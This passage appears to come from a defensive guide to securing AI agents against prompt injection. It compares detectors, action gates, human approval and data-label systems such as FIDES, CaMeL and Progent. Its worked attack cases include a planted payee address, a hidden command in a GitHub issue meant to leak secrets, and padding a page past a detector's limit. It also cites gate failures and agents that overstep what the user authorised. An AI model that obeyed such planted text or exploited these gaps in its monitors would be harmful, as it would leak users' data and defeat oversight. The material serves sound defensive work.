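The model that enforces the format also reads the attacker's text, so an injection could cause it to relax the rules. Ordinary code should check the extracted dates, amounts and addresses afterwards. Neither check stops a false value in a valid format. In an example from Yu, Cheng and Liu, a user asks the agent to send a payment to a doctor, but an attacker has planted a different email address for that doctor. The address is well formed and the agent calls only the tools it should, so the payment goes to the attacker.

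### Matching the response to the content

Redaction is enough for most secrets, because the text probably comes from a colleague who made a mistake, and nothing else in it is suspect. A false alarm masks only one string, so the threshold can be fairly low unless the agent works with many file identifiers.

An injection makes everything its author wrote suspect. Removing only the flagged sentence is risky because the detector may have missed other injections. The screen should withhold everything the same person could have written, such as the whole comment or email, and pass the rest of the page if it can separate the two. If the agent needs the withheld text, the screen can quarantine it for review by a person or a stronger detector.

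Polluted results rarely justify stopping a task. It is usually enough to add a date to old facts, give the sources of conflicting values, or replace filler pages.

Attackers can also use a strict response against the operator. Someone who wants an agent to ignore the depot's wiki page could post an obvious injection in the page's comments, so that the screen drops the page and the agent relies on another site. Withholding only the comment prevents this. If the screen has to withhold the whole page, the agent should at least learn that a source is missing.

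### When the detector gives no answer

The rest of the system can treat a crash or timeout as a "clean" verdict. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, most actions go ahead when a hook fails or times out. A mistyped file path can therefore disable a check, and so can an exit code of 1, the usual signal for failure, because only code 2 blocks. Developers can set a hook to block when it fails, but if the hook runs after the tool, blocking does not keep the result from the model. If a check on tool results must fail closed, it should therefore run inside the tool or in a proxy that returns nothing until the check has finished.

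OpenAI's Guardrails library also fails open by default. If a check cannot run, the library reports that the check was not triggered. The guide calls this "fail-safe" mode, although a security engineer would probably expect the term to mean the opposite. In strict mode, the library raises an error instead.

A long text can pass a screen without being fully checked. According to Google Cloud's documentation, its screening service, Model Armor, checks up to 65,536 tokens for injections. If a longer text produces no match, the service returns "execution skipped" instead of "no match found". Code that looks only for a match will treat the two results alike, so an attacker could get past the screen by padding a page. The limit for sensitive data is about 130,000 tokens, so a text of 100,000 tokens can get a valid verdict on secrets but none on injections.

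Model Armor reports what it skipped, but most of the detectors in Liu's comparison cut the text at 512 to 2,048 tokens and return an ordinary score for the part they processed. The screen therefore has to count the tokens itself and treat any text past the limit as unchecked.

LiteLLM's *Model Armor*, a guide to using the service with a program that routes requests to different model providers, lists further cases involving files: attachments over 4 MB, data that does not decode, and links without the file itself. LiteLLM blocks all of these by default, but an operator can change one setting to let them through unscanned.

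Ghadamyari and Habibi's gate lets through any passage that has no score. That is defensible in their experiment, where the model only writes answers and the injections are harmless. Canary screens text for agents that may have powerful tools, and it blocks the text when the verdict is uncertain. Three detectors, each built on a different language model, read the text. They have no tools and may answer only "harmful" or "harmless". A separate program counts the votes and lets the text through only if at least two detectors answer "harmless". A missing or malformed vote never counts as "harmless", so if one detector crashes and the other two disagree, the program blocks the text.

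Voting reduces errors if the detectors fail on different texts. If three detectors each missed a share m of attacks independently, at least two would miss the same attack with probability 3m²(1 − m) + m³, which is 0.7% for m = 5%. But detectors often share weaknesses, and GitHub Next lists tracking shared failures as future work.

GitHub Next tested the tool on 590 inputs, half of them harmful. The inputs were changes to software packages and conversations with or without an injection. The best voting combination of cheaper models missed 4 of the 295 harmful inputs and flagged none of the harmless ones. A single detector using Claude Opus 4.8 missed 3 and also flagged none, so the vote roughly matched a stronger model at less than half its price weighting. Zero false alarms in 295 harmless inputs is still compatible with a false alarm rate of 1%, which would produce the 100 false alarms a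 day in the opening example.

Failing closed also has a drawback, because the agent stops working whenever the screen fails. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, addresses this by separating ordinary work from emergency actions. If the gate fails, the robot is not allowed to continue its mission, but it can still stop moving, release a dangerous grip, return to a marked safe position or call for help. An office agent could similarly keep the ability to save its work, tell the user what happened and ask for a person, while losing access to outside content and to tools that change anything.

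These cases suggest the following defaults for an agent that can act on the outside world:

| Failure | Default |
|---|---|
| Timeout or crash | Retry once, then return an error in place of the result |
| Text longer than the detector can read | Scan it in overlapping pieces, and pass only the pieces that have a verdict |
| Unreadable or encrypted file | Convert it to text and scan that, or hold the file in quarantine |
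| Request quota used up | Queue the result until the detector is available |
| Whole screen unavailable | Stop reading outside content and allow only a short list of safe actions |
| Pollution detector alone unavailable | Pass the result with a note that nobody has checked its quality |

The pollution check can fail open because most pollution is accidental, and stopping every task would do more harm than a somewhat worse answer. It should not fail open for a value that a payment or another serious action depends on.

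### A "clean" verdict grants nothing

The operator first decides which actions the agent may take after reading unscreened text from a given source. A "flagged" verdict may remove actions from this set, but a "clean" verdict must leave the set unchanged. An attacker who fools the detector then gains no more than if there had been no detector.

Designers can break the rule without noticing. A mail tool might skip its usual confirmation when every page the agent read was judged clean, or an agent's long-term memory might store clean pages as trusted facts. In both cases, a fooled detector leaves the user worse off than they would be with no detector. Canary carries a similar risk, because a "harmless" result lets a more capable agent read the text "with more confidence". It is reasonable for that agent to read the text, but it should keep the limits it would have for any untrusted material.

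If a Claude Code hook that runs before a tool call exits without output, the call still goes through the normal permission checks. But the hook can also return an explicit "allow". A script that did this after each "clean" verdict could turn missed injections into approved actions, so a detector's hook should only deny or exit without output.

A "clean" verdict adds very little assurance, even though it is nearly always right. In the opening example, the detector returns about 9,893 clean verdicts a day and only three are wrong, which makes them 99.97% accurate, but 99.9% of the results were harmless before the detector ran. And an attacker who can test texts against the same detector will send one that it passes.

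## Adding an action gate that ignores the detector's verdict

An injection does damage only if the detector passes it, the agent acts on it and nothing stops the resulting tool call. An action gate can block that call. How much safety the gate adds depends on how well it blocks attacks that got past the detector, and its average error rate can be a poor measure of this.

### When miss rates multiply

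Let D mean that the detector misses an injection, and G that the gate allows the harmful call. If the agent always obeys an injection it reads, the attack succeeds with probability

P(D and G) = P(D) × P(G | D)

P(G | D) is the gate's miss rate on attacks that the detector missed. If it equals the gate's overall miss rate, the failures are independent and an operator can multiply the two published figures. A detector that misses 30% of injections and a gate that misses 5.7% of harmful calls would then together let through 0.30 × 0.057, or 1.7%, of attacks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this arithmetic as the claim behind layered defence, and criticises people for recommending layers without calculating how much protection each one adds.

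If the failures are not independent, the figure can be as high as 5.7%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. With d and g for the two miss rates and ρ for the correlation between the misses,

P(both miss) = d·g + ρ √( d(1 − d) · g(1 − g) )

In the example, a correlation of 0.2 raises the result from 1.7% to 3.8%. The highest correlation possible with these miss rates, about 0.38, raises it to 5.7%, at which point the detector adds nothing to the gate.

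A patient attacker may be able to beat the detector every time, as the previous section explained. P(D) is then 1, and only P(G | D) remains. The detector still stops careless attacks, but an operator should judge the gate as if the detector were switched off. In the example, that means planning for 5.7% or more.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that measuring layers separately can give misleading results. They attacked seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model break its safety rules. Wherever they had enough data to compare, a larger share of attacks got through the assembled stack than the separate measurements predicted. They used two open models from 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current agents, but the result is a good reason to test the whole system together.

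### What makes two layers miss the same attacks

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested independence on proposed agent actions, including 560 that a gate should block. The gates were a set of 174 text patterns and four language-model judges.

| Pair of gates | Misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
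| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

One judge missed 59 actions. The patterns missed only 7 of those 59, while a second judge missed 29 (49%). The second judge missed only 10.5% of all actions.

To compare pairs, Yang calculated how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate. If g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates, this number is ln P(both miss) / ln g. When a request for human review counted as a miss, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the patterns with one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies hardly helped. A pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was equivalent to 1.26 layers.

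The reason the judges agreed so often is unclear. Some actions may be hard for any judge, and Yang estimates that this explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method. Yang found no correlation between the patterns' misses and the judges', but could not establish independence. On another team's dataset, where every gate missed most cases, the pairs of patterns and judges were only about midway between full dependence and independence. No attacker adapted to the gates in these tests, and someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

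Lowering a gate's miss rate doesn't always make it a better second layer. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the pattern gate's own miss rate fell by a fifth. But the judges already covered every action it newly caught, so the combined system was no safer.

Several design choices make a detector and a gate more likely to fail together:

- **They read the same input.** If the gate also reads the tool result, an attacker can write one text that misleads both.
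- **They use the same model.** A wording that the model misreads in the detector will probably mislead it in the gate.
- **They learned from the same training data.** Two classifiers trained on one collection of known attacks will tend to miss the kinds of attack it leaves out.
- **The gate runs only when the detector flags something.** After a miss, the gate never runs, so P(G | D) is 1.

*Who Guards the Guard?* (Quincozes, Souza and colleagues) reports an example of the last mistake. The researchers' hybrid firewall checked text against fixed patterns and called a language-model guard only if a pattern matched. None of 228 attack runs succeeded on the cases used to develop the firewall. The researchers then froze the design and wrote 42 new attacks and 20 harmless cases. The attack success rate on the new attacks was 54.76%, the same as with the patterns alone, because the firewall never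 called the guard in 744 runs.

A check that runs only on flagged items is still useful for reducing false alarms, as described earlier.

### Gates that do not read tool results

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 as an alternative to asking the user to approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe and a classifier. The probe scans file contents, web pages, command output and other tool results before they enter the context. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the agent still reads it, but the probe adds a warning to distrust it and go back to what the user asked for.

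The classifier is the action gate. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. If a planted line in a file makes the agent try to send a project's passwords to an outside website, the classifier can block the call without receiving the file, because the user didn't ask for anything like that. It doesn't receive the probe's warning either, so it applies the same standard whether or not the probe caught the injection.

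Leaving out the agent's explanations prevents a hijacked agent from persuading the classifier, for example by claiming that the user has already given permission. When Anthropic also gave the classifier tool results and explanations, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user authorised. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

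Many calls never reach the classifier:

1. Tools that only read or search files run without a check, as do calls that match narrow permissions the user has set. Auto mode suspends broader permissions that would allow arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
3. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

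Fixed rules that deny a call or require asking the user still apply before the classifier runs. An outside stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found more misses than Anthropic had reported, particularly because file edits went unchecked.

Because the classifier doesn't read tool results, it can't tell where a value came from. If an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a database lookup or the agent made it up. In the earlier example of a payment to a doctor, the classifier receives a payment the user requested, but no information showing that an attacker planted the email address. The next section covers limits based on the source of each value, which address this problem.

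Attackers can still reach the classifier indirectly. A hijacked agent can put text into a script or a message, which the classifier reads as part of the call. Yang points out that an attacker who controls the text of an action can use it to target the judge.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a similar gate for Chrome's browsing agent, called the User Alignment Critic. After the planning model chooses an action, the critic, a separate model built with Gemini, approves it only if it serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it rejects the action, it gives the planning model feedback for another try. After repeated failures, the planning model can hand control back to the user.

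The critic has less information than Claude Code's classifier, which can examine the full contents of a command. This gives an attacker less opportunity to address the critic directly, but it may also cause the critic to miss a problem. For example, an email to a building's tenants could have the right recipients and purpose but contain something private in its body. Whether the critic could catch this depends on what the metadata includes. Parker publishes no error rates, so an outsider can't estimate P(G | D) for Chrome.

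Chrome combines the critic with limits on the sites an agent may use, requests for confirmation, and a classifier that checks every page for injections. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) describes the critic as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature, which requires a person's approval for high-stakes steps such as payments and mass emails.

### Auto mode's error rates

Auto mode's classifier works in two stages. It is instructed to block if in doubt and first outputs a single yes-or-no token. If that answer is to block, it runs again on the same input, reasons about the case and makes the final decision. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together.

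| Test set | Error measured | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. It also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage would have blocked, so the miss rates roughly triple.

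The 17% is 9 of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee denied or someone flagged afterwards, so it may omit dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The 5.7% is more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, but real thefts may not resemble the generated examples. Neither figure measures how the classifier performs on injections that have already got past the probe, which is the P(G | D) that an operator needs.

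In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it could treat a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. An injection could exploit this by asking for something close to the user's own request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later change under which the classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, whether or not the user has consented. The user has to leave auto mode to run them.

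When the classifier denies a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

A false alarm therefore usually requires only one retry. This matters because even at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 checked calls has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

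Retries also give a hijacked agent more chances. If every attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed 16% of the time, and at least one of 20 would succeed 69% of the time. The real figures are probably much lower, because the classifier will tend to judge similar calls the same way. Still, a gate like this could reasonably stop the task after one denial if the call would have sent private data to a stranger.

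### A gate that reads the agent's reasoning

AlignmentCheck, the judge in Meta's LlamaFirewall, compares the agent's behaviour with the user's goal. In Meta's tests it read the agent's messages, including its reasoning, plans and tool calls. The reasoning can reveal, before the agent acts, that its goal has changed. But an injection that hijacks the agent can also shape what it writes, so Anthropic removes this text.

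*LlamaFirewall* reports results for AlignmentCheck and the injection detector Prompt Guard 2, separately and together, on AgentDojo.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

These figures allow a rough test of whether the two detectors fail independently. Prompt Guard 2 missed 43% of the successful attacks, and AlignmentCheck missed 16%. If their failures were independent, the two together would miss 7%, for an attack success rate of about 1.2%. The measured rate was 1.75%, which means AlignmentCheck missed 23% of the attacks that Prompt Guard 2 had missed, compared with 16% of all the successful attacks.

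The combination is better than either defence alone, but AlignmentCheck provides most of the protection and causes most of the lost work. If an attacker could always get past Prompt Guard 2, the attack success rate would rise to 2.9%, the rate with AlignmentCheck alone.

That figure is probably optimistic. Meta scanned recorded runs of ten models under one well-known type of attack, so nobody adapted the injections to the defences. The test also counted an attack as prevented if either scanner flagged the run at any point. In live use, a flag raised after the agent has sent the data would be too late.

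### A gate that tests what caused a call

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a proposed call depends on the wording of the tool results. An agent asked to summarise a web page should propose saving the summary even if the page contains no instruction to do so. If the agent proposes sending the user's messages to a stranger, that proposal probably came from the page, and it should disappear when the page's text can no longer act as instructions.

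For each proposed call, AttriGuard takes these steps:

1. A language model rewrites the tool results received so far. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also weakens claims that one step requires another.
2. The agent's model runs again with the same request and the same past actions, but with the rewritten results.
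3. If the second run proposes the same tool with the same arguments, the original call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's task.
4. If the second run does not propose the tool at all, the gate blocks the call and returns a warning.

The idea behind this is a quantity that He and colleagues call the control effect. If p is the probability of a call with the original tool results and p₀ its probability with results that can inform the agent but not steer it, the control effect is

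log p − log p₀

A call whose probability drops from 90% to 1% has a control effect of 4.5 (using natural logarithms), while one whose probability drops from 90% to 80% has an effect of only 0.12. Commercial models usually don't provide these probabilities, so AttriGuard only checks whether the call still appears.

The agent could work only from the rewritten text, but rewriting loses details the agent needs. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 62% of tasks when it worked from the rewritten text and 71% when AttriGuard used that text only for checking.

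None of four fixed types of attack succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo in tests by He and colleagues. An attacker who knew the defence and could make 200 attempts per case succeeded in 4 of 61 cases (6.6%) with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model and in 6 of 61 (9.8%) with Llama-3.3-70B. Against the best of the other defences in the comparison, the attacker's success rates were 29.5% and 24.6%. With 500 attempts per case, the rate against AttriGuard on Gemini was still 6.6%.

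All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker could reduce the injection to a hint that the site had more information, and the agent then visited it as a sensible part of its research. The agent still made the call after the rewriting because the call no longer depended on an instruction.

AttriGuard is therefore weakest when the attacker's aim resembles a step in the user's task. The tests excluded tasks where the user lets outside content decide what to do, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list that strangers can edit. Planted facts could also get past AttriGuard, because the rewriting tries to preserve facts. A false email address for the doctor would probably appear in both runs, and the payment would go ahead.

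The second run makes AttriGuard slow, raising the average time per task from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini and from 14 to 41 with Llama. Long tasks also give AttriGuard more chances to block a legitimate call, because every call has to appear again in the second run. He et al. suggest asking the user about flagged calls instead of blocking them, which helps only if the user pays attention.

### A person as the second gate

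People can use knowledge that no model has, such as whether a supplier has really changed its bank account, and they don't share a model's training data. User approval therefore looks like a good second gate, but it only works if people read what they approve.

Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts before auto mode, and later gave a figure of 97%. This doesn't prove users were careless, because most commands are harmless. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

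Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode. The counts below are calculated from the experiment's reported figures.

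| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89.0%) |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11.0%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

People refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

People would have added very little as a second gate behind auto mode. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, people refused only 6, or 5%, which is less than half their overall rate. Adding them would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%, compared with 9.5% if the two gates had failed independently. People mostly caught commands that the model would have blocked anyway, even though a person and a model may seem like very different gates.

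Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files or money at risk, so people may be more careful in their own projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that these effects are unlikely to explain all of it.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different kinds of work, and because a model graded the harm.

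The experiment tested routine prompts that interrupt people many times a day. It is weaker evidence of how people answer a rare question with a clear explanation, such as whether to send $4,000 to an account the user has never paid. The low approval rate for plans suggests that people pay more attention when a question is worth considering. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems.

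An operator should reserve human approval for a few consequential actions and let an automatic gate handle the rest. Each approval request should show the exact recipient, amount or command from the tool call, because an injection may have influenced any summary the agent writes.

Operators should also be careful about counting a request for human review as a success. One judge in Yang's study allowed 8 of the 560 dangerous actions outright, a miss rate of 1.4%, but referred another 47 to a person. If that person refused 13.6% of them, as the testers did, about 41 would still go through, and the real miss rate would be close to 9%.

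## Enforcing limits by data source, permission and destination

Most of the gates described so far use a language model to judge a proposed call, so an attacker can look for wording that misleads the model. The gates in this section apply fixed rules to facts the software already has: where the data came from, which tools the agent may use, and where the data would go. An injection can still fool the agent, but its wording has no effect on the rules.

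### Source labels

The most fully documented system of this kind is FIDES. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, introduced it at Microsoft, and the company now includes an experimental version in its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, every piece of content carries two labels, which depend on its source and not on its wording:

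- Integrity is "trusted" for data the developer controls, such as an internal database, and "untrusted" for anything a stranger could have written, such as an email or a web page.
- Confidentiality is "public", "private" (internal business data) or "user identity" (personal data and credentials, the strictest level).

When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. After an agent reads an untrusted public page and a trusted private file, its context is untrusted and private. Everything the model writes from then on gets the same labels, because nobody can tell which parts of the context influenced the output.

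A finer version replaces the levels with lists of people. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a summary of both. Lists of possible authors grow instead of shrinking, because anyone who could write to either document could have influenced the summary. For data z made from x and y,

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

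Before each tool call, the gate checks the labels against the rules for that tool. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules, which later work calls "trusted action" and "permitted flow". The trusted-action rule allows a call with serious consequences only if both its important arguments and the context that produced it are trusted. The permitted-flow rule allows data to go out only if every recipient is on the list of readers.

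The trusted-action rule can stop the payment to the wrong doctor's address in the earlier example. The address came from text that an outsider could edit, so it is untrusted. A payment tool that requires a trusted payee will block the payment, however ordinary it looks.

### A planted command in a public issue

Microsoft's documentation describes an agent that sorts bug reports (issues) for a software project on GitHub. The agent can read issues, read and write the project's files, and post public comments. An attacker opens an issue that looks like a normal bug report but ends with a command to read the project's secrets file and post its contents as a reply.

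1. The agent reads the issue. The bug report and the planted command arrive in the same result, so both are untrusted and public.
2. The command fools the model.
3. The agent asks to read the secrets file. No rule forbids this, so the call runs. The file is trusted but private, which makes the context untrusted and private.
4. The agent tries to post the secrets as a comment. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the gate refuses.
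5. Had the command told the agent to overwrite a project file instead, the gate would have refused that too, because the write tool does not accept an untrusted context.

None of this depends on anyone noticing the attack. But the protection is incomplete, because by step 4 the secrets are already in the context and have therefore reached the model's provider. Preventing that requires a secret detector on the file tool or a rule that stops the agent from reading the file.

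If the attacker had asked only for a comment with a malicious link, the agent could have posted it before step 3, while the context was still public. As Costa and colleagues point out, a confidentiality rule alone limits the effect of an injection but does not prevent one.

In this example, the developer has turned refusals into approval requests. A person sees which tool the agent wanted to use and which label caused the problem, and can let the call through. The framework's default of blocking the call is safer here, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of dangerous commands.

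### If a "clean" verdict could change a label

Suppose the developer gets tired of refusals and lets an injection detector relabel an issue as trusted whenever its verdict is "clean". This breaks the earlier rule that a "clean" verdict grants nothing. The table shows what an attacker would gain by fooling the detector.

| Attempted action | Why the gate refuses it | After a false "clean" verdict |
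|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a project file | The context is untrusted | Allowed |
| Post the secrets, under the rule in Microsoft's example | The context is private | Still refused |
| Post the secrets, under a rule that accepts either a trusted action or a permitted flow | The context is untrusted, and the public may not read the file | Allowed |

Step 5 would therefore fail, and the attacker could change the project's code. Step 4 would hold because it depends on confidentiality.

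The last row uses a looser rule from *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). A tool may send data if the context is trusted, even when the recipients are not on the list of readers. The rule is reasonable, since a user may want to send a private file to an outsider. But it makes the confidentiality check depend on the integrity label, so wrongly marking the context as trusted defeats both the integrity and confidentiality checks.

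### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

The example switched off FIDES's default setting, which keeps untrusted text away from the main model altogether. With that setting on, the recycling-depot task would run like this:

1. The planner, which is the model that chooses the tools, requests the wiki page. The framework stores the page and gives the planner only a reference, such as "var_12".
2. The planner asks a second model to extract the opening hours from var_12. This model has no tools, and its context contains only the question and the page. The framework stores the answer as var_13, which is also untrusted.
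3. The planner calls the mail tool with var_13 as the message and the tenants' addresses from a trusted list. The framework inserts the text just before the mail goes out.

If the page contains a stranger's instruction to send the address list elsewhere, the second model may follow it, but that model can only write text. The planner never reads the instruction. The attacker can still influence the body of the email, so the tenants might receive false hours or a bad link.

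This arrangement, which the developer Simon Willison proposed as the "Dual LLM pattern", works when the planner can choose its steps without reading the text. It can do so when mailing out opening hours, but not when completing a to-do list, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

Between these extremes, the planner can restrict the second model to a fixed set of answers. If the question is whether the depot opens on Sundays, the answer is one bit. An attacker can flip it but cannot fit an instruction into it, so Costa and colleagues allow a rule to permit such an answer where it would block free text. This is sensible for opening hours but would be a mistake if the question were whether to pay an invoice, because an attacker could trigger the payment by flipping the answer.

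With its rules on, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. When the researchers turned the rules off, some attacks succeeded against every design in the study, so hiding text was not enough by itself.

The guarantee covers data that the agent copies or rewrites, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent files a public ticket only when a private record mentions a certain customer, the ticket can reveal that the record mentions them, even if it contains no private text. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that tracking should also follow influence through rewording, decisions and memory kept between sessions. The paper's system, NeuroTaint, traced such influence much better than a FIDES-style baseline in 400 test scenarios. It runs offline, so it is more useful for auditing calls than for blocking them.

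### What labels cost

One untrusted item restricts the rest of the run. If the issue-sorting agent reads a stranger's bug report and then finds an unrelated typo in the project's manual, it cannot correct the typo. Microsoft acknowledges that its combining rule can be too conservative. A developer can reduce the problem by giving each issue a fresh context, or by having the agent do its privileged work before it reads anything from outside.

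Tools can also lack labels, and by default FIDES treats their output as untrusted and public. This default fails closed for integrity but not for confidentiality, although Microsoft describes it as failing closed. If the developer had forgotten to mark the file reader's output as private, the secrets would have counted as public, and the gate would have let the comment through. An operator whose tools return private data should change the default to private.

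Fixed rules also block legitimate calls, which then fail or need a person's approval. Kolluri and colleagues counted these approvals on AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using OpenAI's o3-mini as the agent's model. The last figure in the table is calculated from the reduction they report.

| Design | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
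| Labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Labels and hidden text (FIDES) | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| FIDES with a planner that knows the rules (Prudentia) | 59.1% | about 17 |

Labels therefore require fewer approvals than asking the user about every consequential call, as many agents do today. The remaining approval requests give the user little detail. Microsoft's version shows which tool and label caused the refusal but doesn't explain further how the context became untrusted.

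Prudentia, the system that Kolluri and colleagues built, can also ask a person to "endorse" an item, which relabels it as trusted. If a user wants the agent to work through an email with ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. But the endorsement is riskier than any single approval, because it would also make a hidden eleventh task trusted. The study assumed that reviewers would stop harmful calls, and Anthropic's experiment gives good reason to doubt that.

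### Fixed plans and shrinking permissions

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) fixes the agent's plan before any outside data arrives, so an injection in that data can change the values the plan uses but cannot add steps to it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, a planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from a text, a model without tools extracts it, and the interpreter stores the value with a record of its sources and permitted readers. Policy functions check these records before each tool call.

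A FIDES planner can read a hidden text if it accepts the restrictions that follow. CaMeL's planner cannot, so CaMeL is poorly suited to tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks on AgentDojo as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Adoption has been slow. In spring 2026, McKerchar noted in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, that no mainstream agent product used CaMeL.

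Progent limits tools and their arguments instead of tracking data. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, illustrate it with a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request. They allow a search for that email and block everything else.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted on Slack, a chat service. The model proposes new rules that also allow reading mail and posting to Slack.
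3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules permit any call that the old ones did not. They do, so the change needs approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes limiting messages to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect at once.
5. Another email contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing permission to send mail, the solver recognises an expansion and holds it for approval.

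In the developers' tests on AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of rule changes needed approval. It also held up in a small test against an adaptive attacker (covered in a later section). The protection in step 5 depends on who approves the expansion. An operator can configure Progent to approve every expansion automatically, but then the stranger would get the inbox. Approving expansions whenever a detector returns "clean" would have the same weakness.

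### Permissions, credentials and outbound traffic

Operators can also limit an agent with ordinary security measures that need no labels. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports on six months of tests by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The agents the team could exploit were usually open to people who didn't need them, could run arbitrary code, could connect to any address, and had access to secrets in plain text. Their usual protections were warnings in the prompt and models that judge the agent's behaviour, and the testers regularly got past them. The testers could talk to most of these agents directly in chats, which gives an attacker more control than planting text in a web page.

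The first measure is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Permission to use a whole tool is usually too broad for this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The vendor and amount are within the agent's limits, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked for. The agent should have authority to pay only approved invoices.

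Lists of permitted commands have a similar weakness. A coding agent needs commands that install packages and run tests, and NVIDIA warns that these can run an attacker's code as easily as the developer's. An agent that is only allowed to write files may still be able to run code by changing a configuration file that another program executes. NVIDIA therefore recommends an isolated environment and a workspace from which nothing can run.

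Permissions also need to be tested in combination. OpenAI points out that an agent with access to sensitive data can disclose it once the agent can also send messages outside. In July 2026, Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reported that steps in coding agents could together leak secrets even when each step was approved.

#### Keeping credentials away from the agent

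McKerchar distinguishes two levels of protection for credentials. At the first level, a separate program adds the password to the agent's request, so the model never reads it. The references described in the section on secrets work this way. They need a list of permitted destinations because the agent still decides where the request goes.

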